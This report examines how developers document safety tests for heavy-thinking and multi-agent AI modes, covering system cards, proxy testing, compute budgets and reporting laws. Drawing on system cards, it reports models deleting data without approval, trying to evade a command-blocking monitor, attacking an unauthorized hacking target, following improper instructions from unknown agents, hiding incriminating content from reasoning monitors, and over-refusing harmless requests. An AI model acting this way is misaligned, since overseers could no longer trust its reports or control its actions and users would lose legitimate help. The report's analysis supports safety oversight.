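In its launch announcement, OpenAI charted ultra's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in the software that browsers use to run JavaScript. The system card reports this benchmark only for the three models, without ultra. Anyone assessing how using several agents affects this ability therefore had to rely on OpenAI's promotional material.

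In the card, OpenAI reports a safety finding about long reasoning. In simulations of its employees' programming work, Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase came from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort levels. The actions remained rare, and the finding concerns a standard model at high effort, not Pro mode.

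OpenAI published a preview of the GPT-5.6 card before making the models generally available, and promised an updated version for the full release. The models became harder to track on 6 August, when OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In the accompanying card, OpenAI distinguished the versions by month, so a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" should be reported with a month as well as an effort level.

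### GPT-6 and the Pro mode on sale now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced the model. The Next Web (2026) reported a day later that a Pro version would be available on paid plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, does not mention Pro, but says that OpenAI monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in every external use of Astra that involves tools. GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra, so OpenAI's wording implies that this safeguard also covers Pro when it uses tools.

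OpenAI ran several of the card's alignment tests at maximum reasoning effort and says so beside the results. In one test, a second model blocks a command that the tested model tries to run. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Another test gives the model an extremely hard hacking problem, with an easier target nearby that it has no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried to attack it.

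OpenAI's launch page lists Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same hacking test, but doesn't state the effort level. A difference in effort might explain the seven-point gap. Readers of the launch page alone would not know that Sol behaved worse in the card's maximum-effort runs.

These tests show how one agent behaves when it thinks for longer, but OpenAI acknowledges in the card that there is a gap in its testing of groups of agents. OpenAI tested whether a model would follow improper instructions from unknown agents on a simulated message board. Astra used the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions, whereas Sol followed them in 52%. OpenAI did not measure communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, though it had noticed such communication in internal testing. This gap is also relevant to ultra, which has several agents working for one user.

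OpenAI has kept a dated log of changes to the Astra card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after discovering that it had configured the tests wrongly, and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. Dots, like Pro, are a product built on an existing model, so a similar appendix would suit Pro too.

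The September card is a better starting point for Pro subscribers than the two newer ones, because Pro still runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the October update to those two models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

### Google's February 2026 release

Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. The mode had received additional training, so Google could not present it as simply Gemini 2.5 Pro with more compute. The card describes parallel thinking but omits how many attempts the mode makes and what selects among them.

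On 12 February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think without safety results, though it published benchmark scores. Critics objected to the omission, and Google's answer to them changed.

At that point, outside readers could not even use tests of the underlying model as a proxy, because the new Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released. When o3-pro came out, people could read the card for o3, which used the same underlying model. Deep Think users had only the card for Gemini 3 Pro, an older and weaker model.

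Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card a week later, having tested the model mainly in Deep Think mode. OpenAI usually uses the standard model's results to represent the heavy version, but Google relied mostly on the heavy version's results to represent both. The February release was therefore documented late, but the card covered the heavy-thinking mode better than most of OpenAI's cards do. Google may have finished the tests before 12 February, but customers and critics could not have known that during the first week.

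Google has been fairly open about compute in the chart of olympiad-level scores described earlier, but the main results table for the February release gives scores without compute figures.

### xAI and Anthropic

xAI began selling Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 and published its Grok 4 model card on 20 August, about six weeks later. Its Grok 4.20 card is more useful on heavy thinking because it lists the single-agent and multi-agent modes separately. It also includes the note, mentioned earlier, that one honesty test left out the multi-agent mode to avoid interfering with the subagents' instructions.

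That note is a good model for other developers because it identifies a result that does not cover the heavy-thinking mode and gives a technical reason that outsiders can assess. A new version of the test could perhaps leave the subagents' instructions in place. The card is less helpful on how the mode works, and readers must look in xAI's developer documentation for the number of agents.

Anthropic has no separately named heavy-thinking product, so it has no equivalent of GPT-5.4 Pro's missing card. Readers instead need to know which effort level produced each result, because a safety test at medium effort would be only a proxy for one at the highest setting, even though both settings share a name and a card.

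In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 84.8% on the GPQA science test using compute equivalent to 256 attempts, a trained scoring model to select the answer, and up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. A developer can disclose this much in a few words, but Anthropic did not offer this research set-up to customers, so it had less commercial reason to keep the details private.

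### The record by release

Documentation has improved since o3-pro. OpenAI has stated its policy on proxy testing, published results across effort levels and kept a public record of corrections to the Astra card. Google has tested a standard model mainly through its heavy-thinking mode, and xAI has identified a test that excluded its multi-agent mode. Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has much better information on compute than the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, but it does not mention Pro. Descriptions of how Pro works have improved least. OpenAI has confirmed that the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 versions use parallel compute, but not how many attempts they make or what selects among them.

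| Heavy-thinking mode | Released | Closest safety document | Document date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | o3 system card | April 2025 | Standard o3; OpenAI referred readers to this card |
| Grok 4 Heavy | July 2025 | Grok 4 model card | 20 August 2025 | Published about six weeks after launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Its own model card | August 2025 | Deep Think itself |
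| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | GPT-5 system card | 7 August 2025 | Proxy testing, with biology measured on Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 card | 11 December 2025 | Instant and Thinking only |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | A week after release | Tests mainly in Deep Think mode |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking card | 5 March 2026 | Thinking only |
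| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 card | April 2026 | Proxy testing, with exceptions; API safeguards for Pro |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and ultra | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 card | 9 July 2026 | Neither mode named; results by effort level and some high-compute hacking tests |
| GPT-6 Pro | Announced September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra card | 3 September 2026 | The underlying model, with several alignment tests at maximum effort |
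| Grok 4.20, multi-agent mode | 2026 | Grok 4.20 card | 2026 | Both modes listed; one honesty test excludes the multi-agent mode |

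## Whether safety tests of the standard model cover the heavy version

OpenAI explained its proxy testing of GPT-5 Pro in a single sentence, and no developer has published the full argument. A complete version, pieced together from OpenAI's explanations and its defenders' replies to critics, needs four premises:

1. The heavy-thinking mode runs the same weights as the standard model.
2. Outsiders could build a comparable scaffold around the standard model at similar cost.
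3. The developer tested the standard model with enough compute to show what it can do.
4. Combining several attempts or agents creates no new behaviour and weakens no safeguard.

Three of the premises support the claim that the standard model's test results also apply to the heavy version. The fourth, that outsiders could build the same thing with their own scaffolds, supports only the claim that selling the heavy version adds little danger, even if the results don't apply to it.

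### What makes two systems the same model

A model's weights determine the probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. The finished answer a user sees also depends on the instructions, the tools, the length of the reasoning and the method of choosing among attempts, so two systems with the same weights can give different answers to many hard questions.

Changing the effort level is the easiest case because the weights stay fixed and the model still follows a single line of reasoning, so most people would call it the same model. But its scores can change a great deal, which is why OpenAI published curves across effort levels for GPT-5.6.

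With a router, one product name covers two sets of weights. Suppose ChatGPT's fast model gave harmful answers to 1% of borderline requests and its reasoning model to 0.2%. ChatGPT's overall rate would lie between the two, depending on which requests the router sent to each model. Retraining the router could change that rate even if both models stayed the same.

The agents added in a heavy version share the standard model's weights but read different text. A subagent gets its instructions from another copy of the model, and the primary agent reads the subagents' reports. A developer that tests a model on typical user requests learns little about how it responds to messages from other copies of itself.

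OpenAI has used one model's test results to stand in for another's even when the weights were retrained, which should be the clearest case of a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a biology research model trained further from GPT-5.5. OpenAI left out results for other subjects because the model's abilities there were comparable to GPT-5.5's and it had received the same safety training. OpenAI published a card for Rosalind, which only vetted organisations could use, but not for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it sold to subscribers. It seems more likely to publish a card for new weights than for a new way of running old ones, even when the new way of running them adds more capability.

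Gemini 2.5 Deep Think doesn't have the same weights as the standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it received extra reinforcement learning. Google ran its full set of severe-risk tests on Deep Think because of its "exceptional differences" from 2.5 Pro. It tested a preliminary implementation that had a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for handling long outputs than the version it sold. Google judged that these differences didn't meaningfully affect its conclusions. That was probably right, but developers have to judge which differences matter even when they test the heavy version itself.

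Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the missing o3-pro system card. He argued that sharing o3's weights doesn't settle the matter, because a document called a system card should cover more than the model. A card for o3 leaves out what OpenAI added to make o3-pro. His objection shows that o3-pro needed its own description, but not that new safety tests would have given different results.

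### Why outsiders often can't tell

Outsiders can check whether two open-weight systems use the same weights by comparing the files, but with closed systems they have to rely on the developer. OpenAI confirmed that o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each used the same model as the standard version, but critics of GPT-5.4 Pro had to guess whether it did too. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, they complained that they knew of no safety tests for GPT-5.4 Pro. They later added a note accepting that Pro models are "probably just fancy scaffolding" around the Thinking models, but still recommended quick independent risk assessments, arguing that the whole system is meaningfully more capable than the model alone in areas relevant to catastrophic risk.

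Google's February 2026 update of Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not yet been released. Critics and defenders alike at first assumed, with good reason, that it was Gemini 3 Pro with more compute and better software around it. Google called the update Gemini 3 Deep Think and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro in its results table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had also described Deep Think as an "optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro.

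Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, far more than extra thinking adds in the available same-generation comparisons. A gap that large suggested a different base model but couldn't identify which one, and a new scaffold might have explained part of it.

Google's wording still leaves it unclear whether Deep Think shares weights with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google describes Deep Think as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) similarly describes 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and 3.1 Pro is clearly not just Gemini 3 Pro with different settings.

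### Could outsiders build the same thing?

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that Deep Think's critics were missing the point. Brown argued that a model's capabilities now depend on how much compute someone uses to run it, and that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already go far beyond Deep Think. If developers tested models with this in mind, Brown thought, the release of Deep Think would probably change little about safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro, except that it made good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

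Brown was defending a competitor, but OpenAI benefits from the same reasoning whenever it sells a Pro version without separate tests.

Some evidence supports Brown. People outside the company that built the model got much of the benefit of a heavy-thinking mode from a standard one, both with the HEAVYSKILL procedure and with the general-purpose scaffold in which GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.4 Pro on the hypergraph problem.

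The Deep Think release was a poor example, however, because Brown's comparison assumed the wrong base model. In February, outsiders could build a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro but not yet around 3.1 Pro. Their scaffold would have had to produce the whole 53.5-point gain on ARC-AGI-2, while Google got most of it from the newer model. Brown's broader claim could still be true of scaffolds built around other companies' models.

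OpenAI does not give customers its models' full reasoning traces, so an outside scaffold has to choose among attempts without seeing how the model reached them. OpenAI's own selector may be able to see that reasoning. An outside scaffold can ask the model to summarize its reasoning in each visible answer, but the model may leave out the step where it went wrong. The HEAVYSKILL results suggest that combining attempts can still help when the reasoning is hidden. Those researchers couldn't see GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning either, yet combining eight attempts raised its score on BeyondAIME by almost ten points. Outsiders could measure the remaining difference by giving GPT-5.4 in their own scaffold and GPT-5.4 Pro the same questions at the same cost.

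A home-made system costs more than the price of its tokens. Someone also has to know that parallel attempts help, write the software, choose a selector and fix what breaks. That work adds a fixed cost on top of the cost of each question. A developer that sells a finished heavy-thinking mode removes this fixed cost for every customer.

F is negligible for a government hacking team but may be prohibitive for someone with no technical training. This matters because developers define some of their risk thresholds by what unskilled people could do. Examples include OpenAI's High level in biology and a similar Google level for "a low-resourced actor" seeking to cause mass casualties. Testing what experts can get from a model doesn't show how much a packaged product would help unskilled people.

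F is also falling, because a novice can now ask a programming agent to write the scaffold or give the agent the HEAVYSKILL document. The packaging objection was therefore stronger when o3-pro came out in 2025 than it is for models that can already direct subagents.

If outsiders can match the heavy-thinking mode by running the standard model in a similar scaffold, the standard model could already reach that level when it went on sale, and the developer should have tested it that way beforehand. If they can't, the heavy-thinking mode offers something new and needs its own tests.

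### Did the tests use enough compute?

Brown's defence depends on a condition that Brown says developers rarely meet. Brown pointed out that most of the safety frameworks behind system cards date from around 2023, before extra test-time compute made such a large difference. Brown saw a massive gap between GPT-5.2 at low and extra-high effort on the hardest tests, but few benchmarks apart from ARC-AGI took compute into account. In a 2026 conference talk, Brown extended the complaint about single scores to safety trends.

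OpenAI has since changed part of its practice. In the card for its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it assesses capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". It measures safety behaviour, such as how models respond to disallowed requests and mental health conversations, at the lowest effort setting it offers, because that setting represents most use.

A severe-risk assessment should look for the most a model can do, and a test of everyday behaviour should resemble everyday use. But this leaves OpenAI's safety-behaviour results coming from Instant, the setting furthest from Pro. A Pro subscriber who wants to know how often Pro gives harmful advice would have to extrapolate from those results.

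The same weights can also do more than a run at maximum effort shows. GPT-5.4 Pro still led GPT-5.4 on the GIM test after extra effort had stopped helping, and that lead probably came mostly from parallel attempts.

Repeated attempts come closer to an upper bound. Suppose that a model solves a dangerous problem in 5% of independent attempts. A single-attempt test gives 5%. If the evaluator allows twelve attempts and counts any success, the figure rises to

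1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

A heavy-thinking mode with 16 attempts and a perfect selector would reach 56%. A test that allows 12 attempts therefore gives a fair idea of what the mode can do, but the single-attempt score is badly misleading. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its hacking tests of GPT-5, and Google allowed 10 to 50 in most of its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

This calculation covers systems that pick one of several attempts as the answer. A model that combines the attempts into a new answer can occasionally solve a problem that every attempt missed, and agents that split up the work may complete a job too long for any single run. To cover these systems, a developer has to test synthesis and division of labour directly, or show that success levels off well before the compute budget runs out.

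xAI's evidence is thinner. In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI tested the model in single-agent mode unless it stated otherwise, and all the results on dangerous capabilities come from that mode. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because its score did not exceed the best systems' scores. That conclusion may be true of the sixteen-agent version as well, but the card has no multi-agent score to support it.

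### Does combining attempts change behaviour?

Two systems can have equal knowledge and still differ in how often they refuse harmful requests or detect their own errors. Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from a model in 1% of attempts. If a heavy-thinking mode makes sixteen independent attempts, the chance that at least one contains the harmful answer is about 15%.

Whether the user sees a harmful answer depends on the selector. Picking an attempt at random leaves the risk at 1%. A majority vote between refusing and answering would reduce it almost to zero. But a selector that ranks detailed, helpful answers above refusals could raise it to nearly 15%. The same weights can therefore be safer or less safe in a heavy-thinking mode, and developers seldom disclose which kind of selector they use.

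In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports resistance to jailbreaks by the number of attacks allowed, which is a measure that suits this problem. Astra passes at n attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The test is harsher than sixteen drafts of one reply because the attackers can change their approach as they go, and it leaves out the classifiers that protect OpenAI's products. A reader who knew how many attempts Pro makes could still use these results to estimate a rough worst case.

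xAI has published the most direct comparison of behaviour in the two kinds of system. The table gives the xAI results for Grok 4.20, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% | 2% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint | 4% | 3% |
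| Shifts its view to suit the user's beliefs | 35% | 38% |
| Calibration error | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 30% | Not reported |
| Obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads | 33% | Not reported |
| Lies under pressure | 27% | Not reported |

For refusals, the standard model works well as a proxy here. The rate rises from 1% to 2%, but xAI rounded both figures, so the true rates could be almost the same. If four agents had made independent attempts and the system had returned a harmful answer whenever any agent produced one, the rate would have been about 4%.

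Calibration changed more. xAI asked Grok questions from Humanity's Last Exam and had it state its confidence in each answer. It sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, then compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The two typically differed by about 26 percentage points for the heavy version (an error of 0.26) and 19 points for the single agent. Both did much better than Grok 4, which had a difference of 58 points.

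One possible reason is that agents running on the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. If several of them agree on a wrong answer, the leader may treat their agreement as confirmation. xAI doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, someone who relies on the single-agent result would trust the multi-agent version's stated confidence too much, probably on the hard questions people choose it for.

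The three missing results concern behaviour that using several agents could plausibly change. xAI explains why it left out the test for lying, but not the other two. When agents read web pages and pass on what they find, malicious instructions can enter the system in more ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in one set of tests, up from 96.23% previously. If sixteen subagents each met one such attack and their chances were independent, all sixteen would resist 97% of the time at the newer rate and 54% at the older one. A single agent that read the same sixteen pages would run a similar risk, so the danger comes mostly from how much the system reads, and a system with several agents can read more.

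Safeguards that monitor a model while it works may carry over better to the heavy version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it. These should also work on parallel attempts if OpenAI runs them on every attempt. A harmful task split into innocent-looking parts is harder for the classifiers to catch. OpenAI also has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which may help if they can analyze all the subagents' work together.

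Another safeguard, monitoring a model's reasoning, generally works better when the reasoning is longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read GPT-5.5's reasoning trace and tried to infer how GPT-5.5 was behaving. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind today's Pro mode, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating. So a longer trace doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect misbehavior.

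Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety behaviour did not carry over to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. On Google's automated tests, Deep Think did 16.3 points better than 2.5 Pro on text safety but 9.9 points worse at following instructions while staying safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google had trained Deep Think further, so these changes can't be attributed to parallel thinking alone.

### OpenAI's exceptions and Google's hacking tests

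OpenAI makes exceptions to its own proxy argument. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology, where the standard model was close to a threshold, and it allowed for further exceptions in the GPT-5.5 card. It has therefore accepted that the same weights can need a different assessment when they get more compute.

Google's cybersecurity results seem to support the view that safety tests of the standard model also cover the heavy version. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, so Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, its heavy-thinking mode. After accounting for running costs, the testers found that the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think. Even with a lot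 of compute, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable.

On a fixed budget, a heavy-thinking mode can give an attacker a lower chance of success than the standard model. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one standard attempt at a hacking challenge costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, that one Deep Think attempt costs $10 and succeeds 50% of the time, and that attempts are independent. For $10, an attacker could buy one Deep Think attempt or ten standard ones, which have an 89% chance of at least one success. With $100, either approach would almost certainly succeed.

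In a hacking challenge, the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't. A heavy-thinking mode's selector adds little here, because it isn't needed to find the successful attempt. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google counted most of its hacking challenges as solved if any of the allowed attempts succeeded. If Google did the same for 3.1 Pro, the standard model already had the main benefit of parallel thinking during the test.

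Biology differs from cybersecurity because a novice with ten plans for a laboratory procedure can't tell which would work without expert knowledge or a long and risky experiment. A system that compares the plans and removes the errors could provide the judgement the novice lacks. OpenAI's decision to test Pro in biology is therefore compatible with Google's result in cybersecurity.

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think fit this account, though the mode's extra training makes them weaker evidence. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every biology and chemistry benchmark Google reported. In a separate exercise, 15 internal and external experts judged that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack. Google concluded that the mode had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini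 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and Google did not consider Deep Think's improvement on the main set of hacking challenges substantial.

The finding on Gemini 3.1 Pro covers one model in one area, and the card gives neither the scores nor the amounts of compute. It still creates a problem in the other four risk areas, where Google also relies on Deep Think results to assess the standard model. That is safe if the heavy version is always at least as capable, but in cybersecurity the standard model did better for the same money. Google would need a cost comparison in the other areas to rule out the same result there.

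### When the standard model's results are enough

None of the four premises holds for every heavy-thinking mode, but each holds under conditions that a developer could document.

| Premise | Holds when | Known exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The developer confirms it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had extra training |
| Outsiders could build it | The standard model is on sale, and the user can write a scaffold or get an agent to do it | The base model of February's Deep Think was not yet on sale |
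| Enough compute | Tests allow at least as many attempts as the mode makes, and scores have levelled off | xAI tested Grok 4.20's dangerous capabilities with one agent |
| Combining changes nothing | Tests in both modes agree, as for Grok 4.20's plain refusals | Grok 4.20's calibration was worse with several agents |

The conditions matter most when the standard model is just below a risk threshold. If it is far below, a modest gain from extra thinking won't change the rating. If the standard model already has the highest rating, the heavy version can't be rated higher, although it could still be harder to protect. For example, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical.

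*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has deployed externally to reach High in AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI must therefore have rated GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6 Pro runs on, below High. Its successor reached High within three months. By the reasoning that led OpenAI to test GPT-5 Pro separately in biology, a separate test of GPT-6 Pro would be most useful in self-improvement.

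## Why documentation falls behind

OpenAI and Google have both tested heavy-thinking modes separately when they thought it mattered, so they know how. Several things could explain why they don't always do it. Reporting duties apply to new models, not new settings. Testing at high compute is slow and expensive, and developers want to keep their methods from rivals. Releases may also come faster than anyone can write reports. Academic studies often appear after newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

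### Reporting duties and what triggers them

A few words in each law or company policy decide when a developer has to test or report again.

| Text | Trigger | Date | Would a heavy-thinking mode on existing weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Unsettled, probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same words | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Unsettled, but officials can add requirements |
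| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Reasons for accepting the risk "materially undermined" | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the extra compute undermines those reasons |
| Google's framework | "Material increases in performance" that could undermine those reasons | Version of 17 April 2026 | Unsettled |
| OpenAI's framework | Basis for accepting the risk "materially undermined" | Published 28 May 2026 | Unsettled |

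Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, do not include "substantially modified".

The statute defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer has to add the computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the training total, but parallel attempts add nothing to it. The text better fits the narrower reading, that running copies of a model in parallel does not make it a substantially different system. A lawyer could still argue that sixteen coordinated copies are substantially different from one, because the statute defines an AI model broadly, as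 an "engineered or machine-based system" that produces outputs from inputs.

Even if the heavy-thinking mode counted, the report could contain little more than a release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer also has to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, but that framework might not call for a separate test of the mode.

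The trigger also made no difference to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released it on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a report was due anyway if the underlying model was over the threshold. It is unclear whether an assessment of a model has to cover every mode the developer sells.

Google's February update of Deep Think gave customers access to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12 February, a week before Google published the model's card. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use. If 3.1 Pro was a new or substantially modified frontier model, its report was arguably due on 12 February, even though Google said at one stage that its own framework did not require a Deep Think report.

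New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Most of the late changes bring it into line with California's law, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The Act is not yet in force, so it can't have influenced any release so far. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Officials could probably use that power later to require reports on heavy-thinking modes without a new vote by legislators.

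Developers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice or in some other way. Signatories send a report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, which oversees these rules, and update it if something has "materially undermined" their reasons for accepting the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of changes that could undermine those reasons, including further training after the main run, access to more tools, and an "increase in inference compute".

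This text comes closest of any in the table to naming heavy-thinking modes. A developer that added one to an existing model would need to update its report if the extra compute changed the model's abilities enough to weaken the safety argument. It probably wouldn't need to if it had already tested the model with that much compute, because signatories don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

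It is less clear when the update is due. A signatory must finish it before release if the cause is "a deliberate change to a model", but a company could argue that a new setting changes the product, not the model. The introduction to the code supports both sides. According to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the rules cover models "and not AI systems", yet risk assessments should account for the computing resources available at inference time.

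Even a clear duty to report to the AI Office would not give the public a document. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only "as necessary", so the AI Office could have a full report on a Pro mode without subscribers being able to read it. The Office's enforcement powers are also new. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later.

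Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new model for severe risks before first releasing it outside the company. A later version gets another full assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A heavy-thinking mode could meet both conditions. But Google typically checks for such changes after further training, and a mode that only adds parallel attempts involves no training. Google also says it tries to use appropriate scaffolding and inference compute in its tests, so the first assessment may already account for the mode.

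In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with both SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has been modified enough to need a new report. OpenAI's framework does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". The nearest passage, which applies only to models under EU law, gives further training, riskier integration into OpenAI's systems, and serious incidents as examples of reasons to update a report. It omits the EU code's example of increased inference compute.

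OpenAI presents these only as examples, and Pro mode might count as an integration, so the wording doesn't exclude Pro. OpenAI also says it treats one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may get from a model. If its safety margins are wide enough to cover Pro, a separate test would add less, but OpenAI doesn't say how wide they are.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish system cards at release and update them when models are "substantially modified". Unless the law defines that phrase, the ambiguity in California's rules would apply nationwide.

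The wording of these duties can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card in June 2025, before any of them applied. A voluntary pledge with broader wording didn't prevent the later gaps either. Under the G7's 2023 code of conduct, companies promised to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems", a term that covers heavy-thinking modes on any reading.

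### The cost of testing

Suppose an evaluator wants to run a 500-question test ten times, which takes 5,000 queries. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes a price per heavy query, so the evaluator has to estimate one from tokens. Google has charged developers $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon since 1 December. The table applies that price to the background section's examples of a 300-token reply and 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and assumes the heavy-thinking mode makes sixteen attempts.

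| Type of query | Output tokens | Cost per query | Cost of 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reply | 300 | $0.006 | $30 |
| One line of reasoning | 20,300 | $0.41 | $2,030 |
| Heavy-thinking mode, sixteen attempts | 324,800 | $6.50 | $32,480 |

The figure of sixteen attempts is a guess, and using 64 would raise the bill to about $130,000. The estimate also leaves out input tokens and the step that merges the attempts. It is still in a realistic range, since Artificial Analysis measured $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort without Pro mode. At that rate, 5,000 tasks would cost $31,200.

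Tests in which agents act over many steps can cost far more, as ARC Prize's $152,000 bill for four Astra results showed.

Evaluators repeat a test to average out luck. If a model had an even chance of getting each question right, luck alone could shift its score in one run by about 4.4 percentage points either way. Averaging ten runs would cut that to about 1.4 points. Measuring a four-point advantage therefore takes several runs. But a single run, at about $3,250, would be enough to notice that a heavy-thinking mode scored 15 points higher on a dangerous task.

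Running tasks in parallel makes waiting time less of a problem. Astra took about 22 minutes per task at maximum effort. At that rate, 5,000 tasks would take 77 days one after another but less than 19 hours with 100 running at once. Tests are harder to speed up when experts have to read the answers. Researchers who can only use a mode through a subscription can't run 100 queries at once and may reach a weekly message limit.

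These costs are a poor excuse for a large developer to skip the tests. At retail prices, the 5,000-query test would cost less than 65 subscribers to OpenAI's $500 plan pay in a month, and twenty such tests would cost about $650,000. OpenAI would pay less than retail. Google has already shown that a developer can afford to run most of a model's severe-risk tests in heavy-thinking mode.

For outsiders, the same sums can determine whether a test gets run at all. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* describes how two people accidentally spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, had used Pro instead of Thinking. The mistake led them to notice how much better Pro did. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them.

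They call cost the main obstacle to the quick independent assessments they recommend, though they expect funders to be interested.

### Secrecy and copying

Developers have a commercial reason to hide how their heavy-thinking modes work. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A full reasoning trace is especially useful for this because it includes the method as well as the answer. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small model in one of the HEAVYSKILL experiments, by training an existing Qwen model on R1's outputs. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning.

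A heavy-thinking mode gives rivals even better material to copy, because its selector has already discarded many of the wrong attempts. Rivals may also want to copy the selector, especially if the developer trained a private scoring model for it.

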